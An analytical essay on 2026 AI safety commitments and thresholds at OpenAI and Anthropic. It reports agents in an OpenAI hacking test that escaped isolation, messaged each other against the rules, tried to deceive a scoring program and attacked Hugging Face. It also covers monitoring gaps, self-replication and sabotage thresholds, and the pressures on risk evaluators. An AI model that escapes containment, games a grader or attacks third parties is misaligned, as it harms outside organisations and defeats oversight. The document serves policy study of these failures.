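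Whether the new rules cover a model still depends on the setting, because their definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the rules may therefore not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blames for a break-in at another company.

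### Agents that broke out of a test

That break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The company's framework listed cyberattacks as a danger and included criteria for deciding whether a model was safe to release. During the tests, OpenAI relied mainly on isolation. Each agent worked in its own virtual computer, with no open internet access and no permission to contact the others. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

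METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of these agents nevertheless found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, divided up work and took instructions from each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained access to parts of its systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical.

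OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to get solutions to the test. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and had already worked out the expected answers by a shortcut. They believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. But OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

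METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but they relied on OpenAI for the records and on sometimes unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The approximate scale is well supported because it comes from the messages themselves. Their account of the motive is based on the agents' written reasoning, which is good but not conclusive evidence.

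OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read its models' reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but they were not running on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) instead emphasizes that the company had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

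Pachocki describes a mistake about how capable the model was, while the company's statement describes a mistake about the setting. Both accounts can be true, because staff who underestimate a model see little reason to watch it during a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

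The requirement had named the harm and the capability, but it treated the test as a safe way to find out about danger, and the test was where the harm occurred. The safeguard was absent from that setting. The consequence was also weak, because people noticed several signs without stopping the agents for good:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
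- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and decided that they did not need to stop the run.
- On July 4, the agents' activity made an internal service crash. Staff repaired it and blocked the route the agents had used, then resumed the tests on July 7.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected its own agents with the break-in on July 20.

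The managers who handled the crash did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and began to rewrite its framework. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they receive a serious alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which may help explain why the company had been selective about what it monitored. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of looking for a workaround.

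In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also exceeded the intended limits in tests run by two outside partners.

### A model without a threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. The company's safety policy did not require this. None of the four capability thresholds in the policy's February 2026 version concerns helping people to hack, and the July 2026 version has the same four. The version in force at the time of the announcement came between those two.

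The omission partly reflects the policy's scope. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, which it describes as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and deals with other harms through separate rules on how customers may use its models. Its 2024 policy had already listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed more study, and had mentioned releasing models with advanced hacking skills in phases or only to certain users, which is close to what the company did with Mythos.

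In one case, according to Epoch AI, Mythos built an attack on a web browser that worked more reliably than the best earlier human attempts. Anthropic gave this leap in ability as its reason for restricting the model, which it offered to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it specified no test result that would trigger a safeguard and no consequence if the safeguard was not ready. Anthropic still chose not to release Mythos to everyone, which was more cautious than its thresholds required. This is evidence that a developer can respond well to a danger its written requirements do not cover. But outsiders had no requirement they could use to judge whether the company had complied, and a release to everyone would not have crossed any hacking threshold.

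The same problem arose when the company eased the restriction. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The four thresholds included no standard for judging whether those safeguards were good enough against hackers. Anthropic revised the policy three times between the restriction and July 8 but did not add a threshold for hacking.

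A restriction also provides only a limited delay. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported estimates that a leading freely downloadable model had about the same hacking ability as Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. Mythos was so far above the earlier trend that it was hard to tell how long downloadable models would take to match it.

### Whether nobody anticipated it

In all four cases, someone had seen at least part of the danger beforehand, although people often say after a failure that nobody could have anticipated it.

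| Case | Earlier sign | Main surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Signs beside the road told people not to cross there | Setting |
| Draft AI Act | OpenAI had offered customers a general-purpose model since 2020 | Level and date |
| Hugging Face | Other models had tried to get out of tests | Setting, and the scale of cooperation |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic had listed hacking for study in 2024 | Level and date |

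Pedestrians are known to cross roads away from crosswalks. Where Herzberg died, the median had decorative brickwork that looked like a path, and four signs forbidding people to cross. An engineer who visited would have had good reason to expect pedestrians, but one who looked only at crash data could have concluded that the stretch was safe, because it had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years.

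The European Commission could have known about general-purpose models when it drafted the AI Act, because OpenAI had made GPT-3 available to customers the year before. In November 2021, the Slovenian government, then chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed an article that would have left most general-purpose systems outside the law unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose. Lawmakers had therefore noticed these systems a year before ChatGPT appeared, but had misjudged how soon they would become good enough to matter to the public.

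The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that earlier tests had shown the best models could carry out such an attack, although the exact details would have been hard to predict. Britain's AI Security Institute had recently described a model that was given an impossible hacking task by mistake and tried to get into the system running the test. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved at all the major AI companies.

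Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites earlier arguments that some of the worst dangers could arise inside an AI company, long before it releases a model. Outside testers usually saw only the finished model, so they could not have caught dangers that arose earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had not captured, which led staff to suspend access to it.

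The cooperation between so many agents is the best candidate for a new kind of danger. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation. It concluded that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or is limited by the attention of individual attackers. Even here, there was a clue that this could happen, because OpenAI had trained its models to work in groups on some tasks. It believes that they extended this behaviour to situations where they were supposed to work alone.

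Hacking was among the first dangers people named, both in OpenAI's 2023 framework and in Karnofsky's tripwires. Mythos was still a surprise because its hacking ability was so strong and came so early, about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend.

The people responsible could not fairly be expected to foresee everything. Someone who knows the outcome can search years of documents for a matching warning and ignore the warnings that came to nothing. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any. The staff who received the June 27 alert, which looks decisive now, had to judge it without knowing what would follow. A warning also helps little if it does not reach the person writing the requirement, just as the late May observations did not reach the managers who handled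 the July crash.

These cases also cannot show how often written requirements fail, because each drew attention only after a requirement had proved inadequate. A requirement that works may leave nothing to investigate. A self-driving car that stops for someone crossing at night does not lead to an NTSB report, and a monitor that halts an agent in its first minute may leave only a line in a company's records. Four failures would be alarming among eight requirements put to the test, but not among 4,000, and nobody has published a count of how many were.

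## Whether a threshold set in advance can be measured when a model reaches it

Nobody can count how often written requirements work without knowing when a model has reached one of their thresholds. AI companies have found this harder to determine than they expected. Anthropic has the longest public record, with nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and a log of the changes. Three of its thresholds have a history long enough to examine. They cover models that can copy themselves, help people make biological weapons, or automate AI research.

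### A trigger that became a checkpoint

Under the 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Such a model might rent computers, run copies of itself on them and earn money to pay for them, which would make it hard to switch off.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, staff would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them. According to the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company made the change because it no longer believed that replication at the level it had chosen called for ASL-3. It had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

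Testers can measure this ability by asking a model to copy itself to a rented server and checking whether it succeeds. But the test doesn't measure how much damage the copies would do or how quickly somebody would shut them down, and Anthropic had misjudged how dangerous the ability was at that level. A developer can therefore describe a capability and a workable test for it early, and still require the wrong safeguard.

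The July 2026 version has no separate threshold for replication. The closest is its threshold for sabotage. Testing a model alone could not show whether it had reached that threshold, because the threshold also depends on how heavily an organisation relies on the model and what the model has access to.

### A laboratory trial overtaken by new models

A model reaches Anthropic's main threshold for biological weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make them. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that a model had reached this threshold and applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It has since looked for better evidence but has not settled the question.

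By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly. The company concluded that it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but that these tests did not support a strong argument that it was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity".

The company also supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do practical work in a real laboratory. It describes the results as still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of software task that the best models can complete grows about sevenfold in a year. Models' abilities in biology may improve at a different pace, but the results of a year-long trial would still apply to a model that the company had probably replaced.

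Because of this delay, a trial can show that there is a danger, but it cannot rule one out for the models in use by the time it ends. If novices did much better with the old model, a developer could reasonably assume that a stronger model would help them at least as much. But if the old model made no difference, the developer would learn little about the new one.

A threshold's wording can also make it hard to tell whether a model has reached it. Suppose a trial found that 5% of novices completed the work with a search engine and 8% with the model. Two careful readers could accept those figures and still disagree about whether the model had helped "significantly". The wording of Karnofsky's suggested tripwire was easier to apply because it specified the attacker's budget, deadline and chance of success.

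### From a measurement to a burden of proof

Anthropic could act in May 2025 without settling the question because its October 2024 policy put the burden of proof on its own staff. A model could stay under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. According to the policy text in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff had to make that case in a report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether it was good enough.

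For example, suppose the company considers the speaking model dangerous if it would fool more than 10% of bank clerks. The fifty staged calls are only a sample, so each result is compatible with a range of true success rates. The table gives the usual 95% range for each result and compares two rules. One requires the safeguard only if the whole range is above 10%, and the other requires it unless the whole range is below 10%.

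| Clerks fooled in 50 calls | Range for the true rate | Safeguard required if testers must show danger | Safeguard required if testers must show safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–7% | No | No |
| 2 | 0.5–14% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 3–22% | No | Yes |
| 9 | 9–31% | No | Yes |
| 10 | Just over 10% to 34% | Yes | Yes |

If the model fools one to nine clerks in 50 calls, the test doesn't settle whether it has reached the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether the rule requires proof of safety or proof of danger. Requiring proof of safety also gives the company a reason to test more thoroughly. If the model fooled eight clerks in 200 calls, the same 4% as two in 50, the range of plausible rates would narrow to about 2–8% and the company could do without the safeguard.

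However, more calls to the model reduce only the error from a small sample. With biological weapons, most of the doubt is about whether the test resembles the real task, and asking the model a thousand more questions about biology would not remove it. Once a model has passed the quick tests, its developer will struggle to show that any stronger model is safe without safeguards. The threshold then stops distinguishing between models, because every new one gets the safeguards by default.

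It may be reasonable for a company worried about weapons to protect a model that might be harmless. But this costs money, and the filters may also block legitimate researchers' questions, which is why Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them.

The rule also gives a company little evidence to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would alert other companies and governments to the danger, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company may act because it can't rule out a danger, but a competitor or legislator can reply that nobody has demonstrated one.

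Finally, the rule is harder to keep when the safeguards are expensive. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost but doubts it could do the same at higher levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". If a developer had promised that level of security whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, one inconclusive test could halt its work indefinitely. The developer would have a strong reason to change the promise or the threshold. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its reasons included the ambiguity of its thresholds, the political climate and the difficulty of meeting the higher requirements alone.

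### Five descriptions of automated research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research more than the other two. The company worries that AI systems that speed up AI research could make every other danger arrive before anyone has tests or safeguards ready.

| Version | What the threshold describes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
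| March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI |
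| July 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without that help |

Testers could roughly check whether a model had reached the entry-level threshold of March 2025 by giving it a junior researcher's tasks and grading the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that threshold with one based on a model's potential effect on the pace of the whole field, which nobody can observe in a test. But the policy compared that pace with a fixed past period, so an outsider could at least work out the baseline.

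Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared actual progress with the progress the company would expect without AI's help. This made the baseline hypothetical, so the company could no longer look it up and had to estimate it.

Both the April and July versions also require that automation, rather than extra staff or computers, could plausibly account for much of the doubling. In April, the requirement was only that a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but since July that further acceleration has had to seem likely.

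### How ninefold becomes 81-fold

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. In the policy's example, compute grows threefold in a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, so the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold one.

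If the baseline gain is G and progress is a times as fast, the yearly gain becomes:

Gᵃ

With G = 9 and a = 2, this gives 81. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so fitting two years of that growth into one would mean a gain of 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold.

Anthropic also warns that doubling its researchers' productivity would not double the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, explains the size of this gap in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute still grows only threefold in the policy's example, better algorithms would have to supply the rest of the 81-fold gain, which is 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three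 times.

Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the number of computers stays the same, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the labour. The company would then need four to nine times as much labour to make discoveries two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up.

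Anthropic staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster in October 2026, which is close to Cotra's figure. The match is weaker than it looks because it depends on assuming that labour accounts for half of discovery. To triple the rate of algorithmic improvement, the company would need about five times as much labour if labour accounted for 70% of discovery, but about 39 times as much if it accounted for 30%.

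The same arithmetic shows what changed in July. Suppose growth in compute stalls, so that progress without AI's help would fall from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. A ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been. This could count as reaching the threshold under the April wording, but it does not under the July wording, because the company has made ninefold gains before.

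Anthropic made the change because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and in this case progress might continue at a steady pace, with AI making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The distinction is sensible, but it means that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching the threshold.

### Just below two

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's claims about this threshold. The earlier review, METR (2026), covered a February report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied heavily on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if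 it had seen only the evidence in the report.

By August 2026, Anthropic was much closer to the threshold. In a public risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

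According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor slightly below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures for one early indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

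With the policy's ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a yearly gain of about 76-fold, and a factor of two corresponds to 81-fold. No available method can reliably distinguish the two. On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's progress up to October, and its estimates vary by far more than the difference between these figures.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Yearly gain if the baseline is ninefold |
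|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Its 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| With other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |

The gains in the last column are only illustrative, because the benchmark index does not directly measure effective compute. METR considered most of the alternative assumptions about equally consistent with the data. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

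The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. That explanation no longer works when the company's unreleased models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

To apply the threshold, somebody also has to judge how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR's rough estimate for October was about 80%, with substantial uncertainty, while Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus, according to Brinsa.

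Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Cotra, who saw only the public version, concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. But according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it.

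The rule for handling doubt probably matters more here than the gap between 1.97 and two. Under the 2024 rule, staff had to show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. They could hardly have shown this for these models when their own report called a factor above two plausible, so stronger safeguards would have been required. Since February 2026, however, the threshold has counted as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been, and the same evidence left it uncrossed. The burden of proof had moved back to whoever thought the model was dangerous, except on the question of AI's contribution, where plausibility is enough.

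### Meeting the threshold by forecast

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amendment to its prospectus, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the same passage:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
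- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The day before the last of these, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible. The safety report covered one existing model, whereas the prospectus was about later ones.

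The policy allows this kind of decision because it applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" doubled progress. Including expectations makes sense because a trend in benchmark scores becomes visible only after several models have appeared, and by then staff have already done the research that produced them. If the company waited for a clear trend, its safeguards would arrive after the acceleration they were supposed to handle.

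But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong by months or years. METR lists forecasts about future models among the material it could not share. The prospectus does not name the models Anthropic has in mind, or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Outsiders therefore know that the company considers the threshold met but can't judge whether it is right.

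### Learning or moving the line

Anthropic may have written its thresholds before anyone understood the abilities they described, then corrected them as it learned more. A less charitable reading is that it changed a threshold whenever a model came close enough for the old wording to impose a burden on the company.

The published reasons support the charitable reading. The July change responds to a real flaw, since under the April wording steady progress could have counted as a runaway acceleration. Anthropic admits in the log that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which a company trying to hide a retreat would have little reason to write. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes AI companies, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing rather alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

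Some changes made the policy stricter. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. In April 2026, it included expected progress in the research threshold, which lets the company act sooner.

Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help teams of experts cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. It now covers damage comparable to that of Covid-19, which is stricter. But the model must also be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, which seems harder to meet than significant help. The new wording is also easier to test, because testers can compare a model with a real specialist.

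The timing supports the suspicious reading. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next safety level before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped the promise in March 2025, two months before it first applied ASL-3. It explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It removed the entry-level research threshold in February 2026, when, by its own account, its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds. The July wording took effect on July 8, a week before the date for which METR found a crossing plausible. The new wording can make it harder, but not easier, to reach that threshold by accelerating progress.

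*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's February rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy, even if people had come to see it as binding. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but people may still be suspicious of its reasons for changing them.

Both readings may be partly right. People examine a threshold most closely when a model is about to reach it, because a mistake in it then becomes expensive. They therefore tend to find the thresholds that are too strict. A threshold that is too lenient can go unnoticed, because no model reaches it and nobody has to pay for a safeguard. A company could have an honest reason for each change and still end up with a more lenient policy.

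The case that Anthropic revised its thresholds because it had learned something is strongest for replication, where it gave a specific reason and replaced the trigger with further testing. For automated research, the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic could report each result against both the old and new wording, much as a drug company has to report the outcome it chose before a trial. Outsiders would then know whether the models of July 15 had crossed the threshold in force until a week earlier.

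## What happened when the promised safeguards were needed

An if-then commitment is tested when a model may have reached the threshold and the safeguard is due. Anthropic faced this test over biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI over hacking in August 2026. Anthropic had described the necessary safeguards well in advance, whereas OpenAI had promised to stop and work them out.

### Classifiers and data limits

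Anthropic's 2023 policy described its ASL-3 safeguards by the results they had to achieve and left the methods to the engineers.

Developers settled on classifiers to guard against misuse. These are separate models that read each request and answer and block dangerous material about weapons. A user who persuades the main model to ignore its refusal training still has to get past the classifiers. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own standard.

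Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He believes the company's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, but much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and make sure that partner companies offering Claude ran the same checks. These teams had different managers and priorities. Karnofsky thinks the published goal gave them a common reason to cooperate, and that without it some teams would not have taken the problem seriously, leaving gaps. Even a few gaps can be enough for an attacker to get through.

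Karnofsky is an insider describing his own project, though he admits he is unsure whether this protection was worth the effort. Some other companies later introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have been following Anthropic's example or their own policies, or they might have done it anyway, so his account remains the best evidence that the promise made a difference.

The record on theft is more mixed. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. This works because the weights are a very large file. If the file were one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits per second (both invented figures), copying it out would take a thief more than nine days, giving the security team time to notice.

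In May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. It no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees with authorised access to the systems that handle the weights. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such people. He thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the narrower standard even without the data limits.

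A company invites suspicion when it narrows a requirement just before having to meet it. The confusion Karnofsky describes is a plausible innocent explanation, but it also shows that the wording was unclear. Twenty months after Anthropic adopted its first policy, the people responsible for meeting the standard did not agree on what it meant.

Karnofsky also worries that the emphasis on weights drew attention away from ordinary security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. A target written early can get people to work hard on the wrong task.

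### Safeguards that nobody knew how to build

Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and the levels above it "largely undefined". It hoped that by the time it needed those levels, governments would see the dangers and help with protections that no company could provide alone.

Staff generally understood the higher levels to mean protecting the weights against state-backed thieves, and perhaps also making the model's safeguards withstand state-backed misuse. RAND had judged the strongest security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. That help did not come, yet Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky could think of only two ways to be ready in time. The company could pause development, potentially for years, or restrict its models so tightly that the effect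 would be similar.

Engineers could build what ASL-3 required. For ASL-4, they could either try approaches that would probably fail and waste money, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

Karnofsky also argues that the unreachable target put pressure on the staff who assessed risk. If they concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause that could badly damage the company. The public might gain little, because the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to make anyone else stop. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to find that the model lacked the ability, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think they made any unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure.

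The staged calls to bank clerks show how this could happen. At present, the company holds back one feature after a fifth success. Suppose it had to close for three years instead. In the fifth call, the clerk hesitates, accepts the copied voice and then asks one more question. The tester has to decide whether to count the call as a success, knowing that doing so would close the company.

Anthropic could relieve this pressure by making the consequence lighter, or by giving the decision to someone who would not suffer that consequence. Karnofsky's argument supports either remedy. Anthropic mainly made the consequence lighter, and it required outside review only in limited circumstances.

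### The withdrawal of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its implied commitment to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short. The commitment was only implied because earlier versions of the policy had reserved the right to change key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, accepts that Anthropic was still responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

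Anthropic's remaining commitments depend partly on its competitors. It promises to do at least as well on safety as they do, and to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must publish a comparison with competitors' models and safeguards, and say what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

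In place of the undefined levels, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. One goal is to automate attacks on its own safeguards and find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. Another is to keep a central record of all its critical development work and have AI search it for signs of sabotage by staff or models. The goals are not binding. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to create much of the pressure that the threat of a pause used to create. He compares the change to a runner who finishes sooner by aiming for a personal best instead of a world record.

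Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite included the ambiguous evidence, the difficulty of acting alone, and governments' turn towards competitiveness and growth. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic could also have kept the promise and relied on an escape clause like the one METR had suggested. Karnofsky thinks that using the clause would have alarmed few people, and that other companies would have learned to drop their own promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. He also thinks that staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans in the meantime. His point about planning is persuasive, but the one about other companies is weaker, because they could draw much the same lesson from Anthropic dropping its promise early, although an early change at least gives outsiders notice.

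Mowshowitz was mainly concerned with trust. Someone may have joined Anthropic because of the commitment, and a legislator may have seen less need for a law. Anthropic's right to amend its policy doesn't settle what it owes them. They also have less reason to rely on its next promise, including the goals in the new roadmap. Karnofsky replies that people should judge a change on its merits, because mistakes in a policy will remain if nobody dares to correct them. Both points can be true, and a company that wants room to correct its mistakes would do well to say from the start which promises it might withdraw and why.

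Williams and Freund had mixed views, because Anthropic now has to publish more but still mostly reports on itself. Other critics point out that the industry has already crossed the red lines people imagined in 2020, and that nobody paused. One likely reason is that an ability seldom arrives all at once. By the time a model clearly has it, weaker versions have been on sale for months and the company has added some protection, so the latest step looks small. This argument supports both Karnofsky's view that companies will not stop by themselves and the view that voluntary promises were never enough.

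Karnofsky said he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Within six months, OpenAI had to decide whether to pause or slow down for that reason.

### What OpenAI had promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

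A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It had not yet specified those standards when it wrote the framework. For the High level, the framework refers to an appendix of example safeguards. For the Critical level, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

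Taken literally, the sentence requires OpenAI to halt only until it has written the standards, which it could do quickly. Other passages are stricter and require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the framework does not define "sufficiently". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the 2025 text clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document was not "much of a commitment".

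The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Four weeks in August

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks, so the company was relying on a kind of containment that kept failing. The break-in at Hugging Face overlapped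 with the events around Astra but did not involve the model.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, right after the break-in | Stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then checked them one by one |
| August 7 | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent |
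| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and a hold on its largest planned run |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

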